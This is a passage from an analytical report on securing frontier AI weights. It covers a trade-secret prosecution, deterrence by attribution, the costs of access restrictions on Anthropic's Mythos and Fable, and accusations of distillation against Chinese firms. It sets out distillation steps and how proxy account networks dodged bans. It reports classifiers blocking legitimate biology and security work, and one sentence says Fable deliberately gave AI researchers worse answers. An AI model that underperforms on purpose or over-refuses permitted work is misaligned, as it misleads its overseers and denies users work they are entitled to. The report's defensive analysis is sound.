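| 2 May 2023 | Last of the main series of uploads | 11 |
| Late December 2023 | Google learns of the conference | 19 |
| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches Ding's home | 19 |
| March 2024 | Arrest | 21 |
| January 2026 | Guilty verdict | 44 |
| 1 September 2026 | Sentence | 51 |

The jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets after hearing that he took more than 2,000 pages, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, which quotes an FBI official calling this the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government,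 according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria upheld the theft counts but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and was ordered to pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing the conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

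An engineer considering a similar theft could draw different lessons from the case. Google caught Ding, and a judge sentenced him to prison. But Google's software missed almost a year of uploads, and a thief who stayed away from investor conferences might have escaped notice for longer. Stealing weights in the same way would be harder, because a thief can't paste terabytes of numbers into a notes application. The ruling also shows that prosecutors can prove who took something and still fail to prove that the thief meant to help a foreign government.

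### Penalties for companies

Companies are easier to punish than states because many of them need foreign investors, customers and suppliers. On 19 October 2026, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with Ding (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). They were Zhisuan, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three partnerships linked to MiraclePlus (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026). MiraclePlus had run the Beijing conference, and prosecutors said it had bought 7 per cent of Zhisuan.

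The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of the entities' shares or debt. That could seriously hurt an investment firm that raises money in the United States, but would hardly affect one that raises all its money in China. Because the sanctions cover an investor, other investors also have a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from. Public accusations alone, such as those American developers have made against Chinese companies over distillation, carry no legal penalty.

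Company managers also travel, which puts them within reach of foreign courts. In August 2014, the Justice Department charged the Chinese businessman Su Bin over the theft of secrets about American military aircraft, and he pleaded guilty in March 2016. None of the five Chinese officers it had indicted three months earlier is publicly known to have faced trial.

### How investigators attribute a cyberattack

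When hackers break in from abroad, the victim usually has no employee to question and no badge records to check. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide the investigation into three levels:

- At the technical level, investigators establish how the intruders got in, using server logs and any malicious code they left behind.
- At the operational level, analysts combine these clues with other intelligence to work out how the attack was organised and what kind of attacker could have carried it out.
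- At the strategic level, officials judge who was responsible, why they did it and how to respond.

Attribution usually becomes less certain as investigators move from how a theft was carried out to who ordered it. They may learn from a log exactly which password a thief used to reach a model's weights, but not whether a president approved the operation. Rid and Buchanan, like Nye, therefore treat attribution as a matter of degree.

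Rid and Buchanan point out that a single mistake can give an attacker away, the reverse of what security experts often say about defence, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. The operators of Duqu, an otherwise skilful spying operation, deleted files from their servers but forgot to make them unrecoverable. However, careful attackers make fewer mistakes, and only governments have the resources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high confidence. Attribution also takes time, and Sakellariadis argues in *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* that slow and uncertain analysis discourages governments from relying on punishment.

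The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in 2015 that attribution works best for the most serious attacks. An attack on a valuable, well-defended target takes more people, tools and time, so it leaves more evidence. The victim also has more reason to pay for a long investigation and to accept the consequences of retaliating. On this view, the many small hacks that go unpunished are weak evidence of whether governments can deter large ones. Rid and Buchanan likewise find that the effort put into an investigation depends largely on the damage.

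Stealing a frontier model from a well-protected developer would be a large operation of this kind. But Lindsay's argument works only if the victim knows that something serious has happened. Copying a file is easier to miss than a power cut because the original stays in place. Rid and Buchanan note that victims may never investigate an intrusion that caused no visible damage, so a developer could mistake the theft of a model for a minor breach.

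When attribution is imperfect, one attacker's aggression can also encourage others. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* describes a model by the economist Sandeep Baliga and his colleagues in which several potential attackers face one defender. If one country becomes more aggressive, the defender becomes more likely to blame it for any new attack, so the others run less risk and become more aggressive too. If everyone expects China to steal American models, for example, another country may think it can steal one and let China take the blame.

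### The 2014 indictments and the 2015 agreement

The best real-world test of whether exposure deters a state began in February 2013, when the security company Mandiant published a report that traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. According to Rid and Buchanan, the hacking described in the report stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level until almost 160 days after publication. The report also helped other companies recognise and block the unit's tools, so fear of punishment may not have been the reason for the drop. Other hacking groups have shut down operations after reports that did not name a country.

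In May 2014, the US Justice Department indicted five of the unit's officers, the first time it had charged foreign government staff with hacking for commercial gain. In April 2015, President Barack Obama authorised sanctions against hackers, and by September, newspapers were reporting that he might soon use them against China. Later that month, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking for commercial advantage.

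FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covered 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. FireEye found 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States, according to The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that the number of break-ins had fallen by 90 per cent in two years. Thirteen groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement, compared with the 60 to 70 Chinese groups that researchers had tracked in 2013, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

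Some Obama administration officials saw the drop in Chinese cyberattacks as proof that their approach had worked, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. Segal (2016) replied in *Cyber Week in Review* that FireEye's figures did not show this, and listed several other possible causes of the drop.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| US indictments and threats of sanctions | The fall began in mid-2014, soon after the indictments, and steepened before the 2015 summit | Other changes happened at the same time |
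| The 2015 agreement | Break-ins stayed at a low level afterwards | The fall began more than a year earlier |
| Xi's military reforms and anti-corruption campaign | They centralised hacking and punished officers who used state resources for private gain | Nobody has measured their effect |
| Stealthier or more selective hacking | FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected | Hard to test with FireEye's data |
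| Better defences | FireEye counted only successful break-ins | Does not explain why the fall began when it did |

FireEye also sold this kind of investigation, so it had an interest in one of the explanations it gave, that public reports such as Mandiant's had helped. The timing fits the indictments and the threat of sanctions better than it fits the agreement, but several of these causes may have worked together.

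The improvement did not last. In December 2018, the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with stealing from companies in at least a dozen countries in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and said the thefts broke the 2015 promise. In July 2021, the United States and its allies blamed hackers linked to the same ministry for attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world. The accused in both cases worked with a civilian ministry, not the army, so part of the earlier fall may reflect a change in who did the hacking.

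The agreement also covered only theft for commercial advantage. A government that stole a frontier model for its army or spy agencies could argue that it had complied, since countries have never agreed to ban spying for national security.

### Would a state accept exposure for a frontier model?

A state might value a frontier model far more than the trade secrets its hackers usually take. According to the attacker's calculation, an attack is worth trying when p·V > c + a·S. To deter the attack, the harm from punishment has to be greater than

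S = (p·V − c) ÷ a

Suppose a government has a 50 per cent chance of stealing a model and expects to spend $1 billion on the attempt. The punishment it would have to fear depends on the value of the model and on how likely punishment is:

| Chance of punishment (a) | Harm needed if the model is worth $10 billion | Harm needed if it is worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $40 billion | $490 billion |
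| 20% | $20 billion | $245 billion |
| 50% | $8 billion | $98 billion |
| 90% | $4.4 billion | $54 billion |

People who expect deterrence to fail assume a value nearer the right-hand column. Leaders who think AI will decide which country is strongest may value catching up almost without limit. The chance of punishment may also be low, because the victim's government has to notice the theft, identify the thief with confidence and then be willing to act. If the chances of these three steps are 50, 80 and 50 per cent, the chance of punishment, a, is 20 per cent. Past penalties have been far smaller than the table shows are needed for deterrence. The 2014 indictments did little to China beyond embarrassing it and restricting where five officers could travel.

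A large trading nation has a lot to lose. China's economy produces roughly $20 trillion a year, so a loss of $20 billion would be only about 0.1 per cent of its annual output, and broad sanctions or tariffs could cost that much. The government imposing them would also lose trade and might face retaliation, and a state considering theft will take that into account.

Export controls on AI chips can also weaken the incentive to steal a model, because they reduce its value to a country that cannot run it at scale. If a shortage of chips halves the value of the $10 billion model, the punishment needed at a 20 per cent risk falls from $20 billion to $7.5 billion. Controls already in force have this effect whether or not anyone traces the theft. The United States already limits sales of advanced AI chips to China, so it can use these limits as a deterrent only by threatening to tighten them or offering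 to relax them in return for restraint.

A victim can also retaliate in kind, for example by sabotaging the computers that run the stolen model or by exposing the thief's other spying operations. Exposure harms the attacker even if no government imposes a penalty, because the attacker may have to replace tools and servers that took years to build. However, Rid and Buchanan warn that states may stop worrying about being caught if they never face serious consequences.

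Both sides accept that states weigh the consequences of their actions. They disagree mainly about how much a frontier model is worth and how likely a firm response is. A developer can do little about the model's value, but it can make a firm response more likely by monitoring its own systems. If better monitoring raises the chance of noticing the theft from 50 to 90 per cent, a rises from 20 to 36 per cent, and the punishment needed to protect the $10 billion model falls from $20 billion to about $11 billion.

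### Punishment after the loss

Ding was sentenced more than four years after his first upload. Open-weight models are now less than a year behind the frontier, so if someone stole a frontier model today and the courts moved at the same speed, open-weight models would probably overtake it long before the thief was sentenced, and the thief would already have had the full benefit of its lead.

Punishing a thief can help only by preventing later thefts. Suppose a developer plans five more models, each with a 20 per cent chance of being stolen. If a harsh response to an earlier theft halves that chance, the expected number of thefts falls from one to 0.5. That reduction is valuable if each theft does limited harm, but it helps little if the first stolen model has already helped someone to cause a disaster or given a rival state a lasting lead in AI research.

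The delay also makes the threat less believable. Before a theft, a government has good reason to threaten severe sanctions. Afterwards, sanctions would hurt its own companies without bringing the weights back, so it may prefer not to impose them. A state considering theft that expects this will not take the threat seriously.

A government can make its threat more credible by committing in advance to act on it. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of January 2023, the law behind the October 2026 sanctions, requires sanctions on foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, according to China Money Network. Even so, the US government did not sanction Ding's company until more than two and a half years after his arrest.

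## What do access restrictions cost legitimate users of powerful models?

Punishment comes too late to recover a stolen model, so developers mostly protect their best models by keeping the weights private and controlling what customers can do. Most customers barely notice these controls, but security professionals, biologists and researchers encounter them constantly, and some organisations cannot use the strongest models at all. The best measurements of these effects come from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which have the same weights but different restrictions.

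### Five forms of access

| Form | Example | What the user can do | What the developer can see and stop | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open service | Claude Fable | Ask anything, though filters block some topics | Sees requests; can block them or close the account | Developer or its cloud provider |
| Service with identity checks | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Do security work that the open service blocks | The same, and knows who the user is | Developer or its cloud provider |
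| Invitation only | Project Glasswing | Use a model that is not on general sale | The same, and chooses every member | Developer or its cloud provider |
| Evaluator access | Government tests before a release | Test the model and its safeguards early | Depends on the agreement; can end the access | Developer or its cloud provider |
| Copy on the customer's machines | The Mistral model that leaked as Miqu | Run the model privately and, in practice, modify it | Little, unless the customer reports it | Customer |

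Only the last form gives someone else a copy of the weights. A government agency that cannot send secret documents to a company's servers may need such a copy, but the developer then depends on the agency to keep it safe.

Evaluators can get access to a model before the public does. Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours looking for ways around its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). But evaluators who use an ordinary account face the same filters as everyone else.

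### Who got Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access for defensive use to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

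In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Most maintain software so widely used that a major attack on it could affect over 100 million people. But *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools. If the number is 200,000, the programme's roughly 200 members were one in a thousand. This fraction understates the programme's benefit, since a repair to the Linux kernel protects everyone who installs it, but a bank outside the programme still could not use Mythos to test its own private software.

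Banks competed for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. JPMorgan had it from the start, and Morgan Stanley's chief executive told analysts in April that his bank did too, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. The same month, an Anthropic executive said British financial institutions would get the model within a week (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, 2026). Yet in May, Payment Expert (2026) understood that no Europe-based institution had access, and reported that the US government had intervened on national security grounds in Anthropic's talks with European banks. The Next Web reports that Germany's central bank had already urged the EU to demand access, arguing that European banks could not otherwise test themselves realistically against an attacker who had the model.

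The restrictions also drew criticism in the United States. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who was struck by "how reliant we are on the judgment of a handful of private actors". Some open-source developers wanted Anthropic to release Mythos so that every defender could use it.

Others doubted that the restrictions kept much from attackers. The security firm AISLE found that open-weight models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, but its researchers had given the models the pieces of code that contained them. Spencer Whitman of Gray Swan, another security firm, told Nolan that the hard part is finding the weak point among millions of lines of code and proving that an attack on it works, both of which Mythos did without help.

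### Requests that Fable blocks

On 9 June, Anthropic released the next version of the model under two names. Glasswing members got Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and everyone else got Fable 5. Fable has classifiers, separate AI systems that screen each conversation for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts at distillation. If a classifier flags a conversation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

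An average that low can hide a near-total block for some professions. If 4 per cent of sessions come from biologists and security staff, and the classifiers interrupt every one of them, the average is still below 5 per cent. Outside testers found large differences between subjects, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*:

| Test | Share that Fable 5 refused or passed to Opus |
|---|---|
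| Artificial Analysis's index of economically useful tasks | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

How much a block hurts a legitimate user depends on whether the weaker model can do the job. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93 per cent when Opus answered the blocked questions and 56 per cent when Vals AI counted them as failures. Opus must therefore have correctly answered at least 37 per cent of the questions. A student asking those questions would hardly have noticed the switch. But customers who reach Fable through their own software get a refusal unless they turn on the fallback to Opus.

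Work at the limit of what AI can do suffers more from access restrictions. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 handed off even his routine work on detecting and investigating attacks. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable also gave AI researchers deliberately worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI.

Comparing the two versions is a more direct measure because only their safeguards differ. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent on the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8. On a test of scientific work, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 75.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6 for Fable 5.2. Both tests understate the loss for a virologist because neither focuses on the subjects that the classifiers cover.

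Anthropic set the classifiers to be overcautious and has since relaxed most of them. The exception was the filter it added to end the government's suspension of Fable 5 in June, which flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its own tests. This mainly helped patients, students and doctors, but *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) concedes that the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. With Fable 5.1, users of Anthropic's programming tool could expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity classifiers, partly because the company now let Fable look for flaws, though not write exploits for them.

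### Proving who you are

Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for fewer restrictions, including on Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers:

| Tier | Extra work allowed | Who can apply | Users | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious code, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
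| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None set |

An individual has to show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. To get the Red Team tier, a small testing firm without an industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized access with the US government, which gives the government a say over which foreign companies can test their own power grids with that access.

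Approval covers only an organisation's own systems. A firm that tests its clients' systems needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let the firm's customers write to the model directly. These rules make it harder for an attacker to pose as a defender, but they favour large firms that already have the paperwork.

### Privacy and stored requests

By default, Anthropic keeps all requests to Mythos and Fable, and the models' answers, for at least 30 days. Many businesses previously had agreements under which it stored nothing. Anthropic says it does this because some attacks are visible only across many requests that each look harmless. Stored conversations also let it check how contractors had used Mythos Preview without permission.

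The policy kept some customers away altogether. Banks, hospitals and law firms could not adopt the models because storing their data outside their control would break privacy rules, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The public also lost an independent measurement of Fable 5 when the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs well-known reasoning tests, refused to run its verified tests on the model because its secret questions would have been stored on Anthropic's servers.

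CX Today's headline is overstated, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default. Anthropic has offered eligible customers a temporary exemption while it introduces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Under this system, the customer stores the records in its own cloud account, where automated monitoring checks them, and the customer's staff do any human review by default. This protects privacy well, but review by the customer's own staff is little help against misuse by the customer. OpenAI has been testing a similar system that sends it only a narrow warning signal rather than the conversation (Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026)).

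### Research that needs the weights

Outside researchers do not get the weights even if they pass an identity check. Through an online service, they can study a model's answers, but they cannot examine its internal calculations, retrain it freely or rerun an old experiment after the developer has changed or withdrawn the model. Scores for Fable are similarly hard to interpret because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time.

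Closed weights limit outside research, including research on how to protect weights. Brown and colleagues tested their compression method, and Liu and colleagues their per-recipient marks, on models much smaller than frontier ones. Anyone planning a defence would want to know whether the results hold for frontier models, but only the developers of those models can test this. There appears to be no estimate of how much research closed weights have prevented.

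### Depending on one supplier

Access restrictions can take a model away from customers within hours. In June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, Anthropic received a US government order on the two models at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The order did not include details of the security concern, and customers lost both models that day. They could still use Anthropic's other models.

The suspension probably denied attackers very little. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that the Amazon researchers had reported Fable 5 finding. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but anyone can download Kimi K2.7 and check its results. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, while foreign members of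 Glasswing waited longer.

### The July letter on open weights

A month later, the debate turned to open-weight models, which no government can switch off. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers. Twenty-five companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

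The signatories argue that open weights let a hospital or start-up run a capable model on its own machines, keep its data there, and avoid depending on one supplier. They think defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that many outside researchers will find faults that a single company misses. They add that closed models can be stolen, can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and leave critical technology with a few providers. They accept that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

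Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it had never sought a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals or foreign armies. Anthropic agrees with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control, but disputes that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei's main example is biology, where an attacker might make a dangerous virus quickly while a vaccine takes years to produce and distribute. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says they would have to be worldwide to work.

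The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* accused Anthropic of inconsistency because it had made the letter's argument in its own defense when Washington shut down Fable 5. The charge is only partly fair, because Anthropic already said in June that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, a position that fits its call for tests.

Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia and Dell sell the hardware that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, and both signed. The two sides disagree more about who bears the burden of proof than about openness in general. The signatories want harm demonstrated before models are restricted, whereas Amodei wants evidence of safety before release. His approach has the stronger case for models with the most dangerous abilities, since Anthropic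 could repair Fable 5 in June but Moonshot cannot repair copies of Kimi K3 that others have downloaded. The case for his approach is much weaker for models that add little to what is already available.

### The comparison with DRM

Access restrictions, like DRM, burden honest customers. Someone who steals the weights avoids the classifiers, waiting times and stored requests. The June shutdown resembles the closure of a music service whose customers lost their songs. But DRM protected the seller's income, while a block on help with biological weapons protects people who have never used the model. Anthropic can also loosen a bad restriction within weeks, whereas film studios could not loosen the restrictions built into DVD players already in people's homes.

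The alternatives also differ, because a pirated song was illegal but at least as good as the paid one, while an open-weight model is usually legal but weaker. Running a large open-weight model also takes dozens of chips or a company to host it. Users can keep Fable for most work and send only the blocked requests to an open-weight model.

A defender whom Fable refuses and who switches to the best open model therefore loses roughly the difference in quality between the two, and an attacker who does the same loses about as much. That difference was still large in July, when Kimi K3 did much worse than the best American models in AISI and CAISI's hacking tests. As open models catch up, refusals set both defenders and attackers back less.

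Identity checks can distinguish defenders from criminals. A defender who passes them gets Mythos, while a criminal must use the open-weight model or falsely claim a credible employer. This is the best argument for accepting the paperwork, but the checks do not help everyone with a legitimate purpose. An independent researcher who writes exploits to test a fix cannot apply for the Red Team tier and may have to use the same open-weight model as the criminal.

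## Do locked weights protect a model's abilities from being copied?

Locking up a model's weights does not stop competitors from copying much of what the model can do, because they can train their own model on the locked model's answers. This is called distillation, and in 2026 Anthropic and the US government accused Chinese companies of doing it on a huge scale. The copy is usually weaker than the original, and the copier needs a capable model to start from.

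### Recording from the loudspeaker

A developer that sells access to a model can keep the weights on guarded servers, but it has to send out the model's answers, and customers can record them. DRM on music has the same problem. A listener who can't break the DRM on a song can still record it by holding a microphone to the loudspeaker, because the DRM has to let the listener hear the music.

A cap on outgoing data could delay someone stealing the weights for years, but it does little against distillation, which uses the same route that serves ordinary customers. If each exchange (one request and its answer) contains 10 kilobytes of text, 150 million exchanges contain 1.5 terabytes, comparable to the size of a large model's weights.

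In written testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) calls the original model the teacher and the one that learns from it the student. A copier typically works in four steps:

1. It writes a large set of requests that cover the abilities it wants, such as repairing faulty programs.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example programs that don't run.
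4. It trains the student until the student's answers resemble the saved ones.

Distillation has legitimate uses. Toner notes that big AI companies routinely use it to turn their own best models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run.

In the traditional form of distillation, as LawAI explains, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to all the possible answers. Suppose a sentence begins "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra a probability of 90 per cent, Sydney 8 and Melbourne 2. Training changes the student's weights to reduce

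loss = −Σ tᵢ ln sᵢ

where tᵢ and sᵢ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to word i. If the student starts with 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the loss is 0.60. It reaches its minimum of 0.38 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. A textbook would teach the student only that Canberra is right, whereas the probabilities also show how tempting each wrong answer is.

A developer can withhold the probabilities, but the copier can still train the student on the text of the teacher's answers. The copier can also have the teacher grade the student's work and use the grades for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

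### What the student learns

No set of answers captures a whole model, so a copier who trains a student model on those answers, a method called distillation, gets mainly the abilities they ask about. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, lists programming, data analysis, logical reasoning and software tool use among the abilities that distillation can improve significantly. Reasoning helps with nearly every task, so the gains can spread. In Anthropic's research, distillation could help a student model move towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contained little about either subject.

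Distillation, like theft of the weights, leaves behind most of the teacher's safeguards, and a copier has no reason to collect refusals. But the teacher's filters can prevent some abilities from being copied. Anthropic reports that Z.ai, which it calls Zhipu, tried to distil Fable's hacking skills and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results.

Some hidden traits pass from a teacher model to a student trained on its outputs only if both started from the same base model, which is the model before later training. In an experiment that Anthropic published with outside researchers, a teacher that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect disappeared when the two had different base models. A developer therefore cannot count on such traits to expose a copy that a rival trained from a different base model.

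Someone who steals weights needs only the hardware to run them, whereas a distiller needs a base model, the chips to train it and engineers who can sort good answers from bad. Distillation does save the copier some computing. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that the American developer's servers produce the training data, which frees Chinese companies' scarce chips for other work.

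### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which resell access through networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

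Anthropic traced the requests through internet addresses and request metadata, the technical details that accompany each message. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and some let Anthropic trace requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek. The timing of MiniMax's requests matched its product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

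The September report accuses seven Chinese companies. It describes the campaign by people affiliated with the technology group Alibaba as the largest Anthropic has measured, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the results to train three versions of its Qwen models.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count | Average per day |
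|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | – | – |

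SenseTime, the seventh company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

Anthropic competes with these companies, and its reports describe the evidence without publishing the account records, so the US government's accusation matters more. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the cyber defence agency CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

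Some details in the advisory do not match model release dates or Anthropic's account. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the first versions of R1 and V3. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but in that case the agencies' dates are wrong. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, while Anthropic mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or Mythos, apparently Zhipu's failed attempt. These discrepancies do not undermine the general accusation, but they are a reason to treat the advisory's specific claims with caution.

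### How much the companies gained

The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek said the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research. They credit the company's success partly to better algorithms, including distillation.

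Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the 150,000 exchanges in the February report would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next big model and probably came from a small team. It describes Moonshot's and MiniMax's use as much broader. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* sets a far lower threshold for a successful attack, at roughly 10,000 transcripts and a real improvement in tests of programming, hacking or biology. Both views can be right, since 10,000 good examples may teach a model one skill without much improving its overall ability.

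The number of exchanges is therefore a poor measure of what a company learned. A direct test would be to train the same student model with and without the distilled data, but only the accused companies can do this for their own models.

### Did naming the companies stop them?

Anthropic partly tested attribution in February, when it published a post showing three companies that fake accounts had not hidden them. If exposure alone deterred them, they should have cut back, but the recorded figures rose. Moonshot's September count was about seven times its February count, and DeepSeek's was about 80 times as high, although it covered only two weeks. By contrast, recorded Chinese break-ins at American companies fell around the time of the 2015 agreement between China and the United States.

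The companies' methods changed as well. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the exchanges for training, so some people who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi were reading Claude's answers. MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to it. SenseTime bought transcripts, which is harder to trace because the buyer doesn't have to contact Anthropic. The companies may have changed methods to avoid being identified again, or just to get data more cheaply.

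The figures cannot show whether the accusations had any effect:

- The February counts have no dates, so nobody can compare the daily rates before and after.
- Anthropic can count only what it detects, and it improved its detection between the two reports.
- The September counts mix different activities. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected.
- Distillation might have grown even faster if Anthropic had said nothing.

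The February post also carried no legal penalty, so it says little about whether attribution would work if sanctions followed.

### Defences against distillation

A single request from a distiller can look ordinary. In February, Anthropic gave the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts and shares technical clues with other developers and cloud companies.

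Anthropic also asks suspicious accounts for proof of identity and bans those that fail to give it. Banning accounts one at a time achieves little, because the proxy service opens new ones. Even when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against all of them at once. Attribution is useful even if it deters nobody, because the developer can use it to identify which accounts to close.

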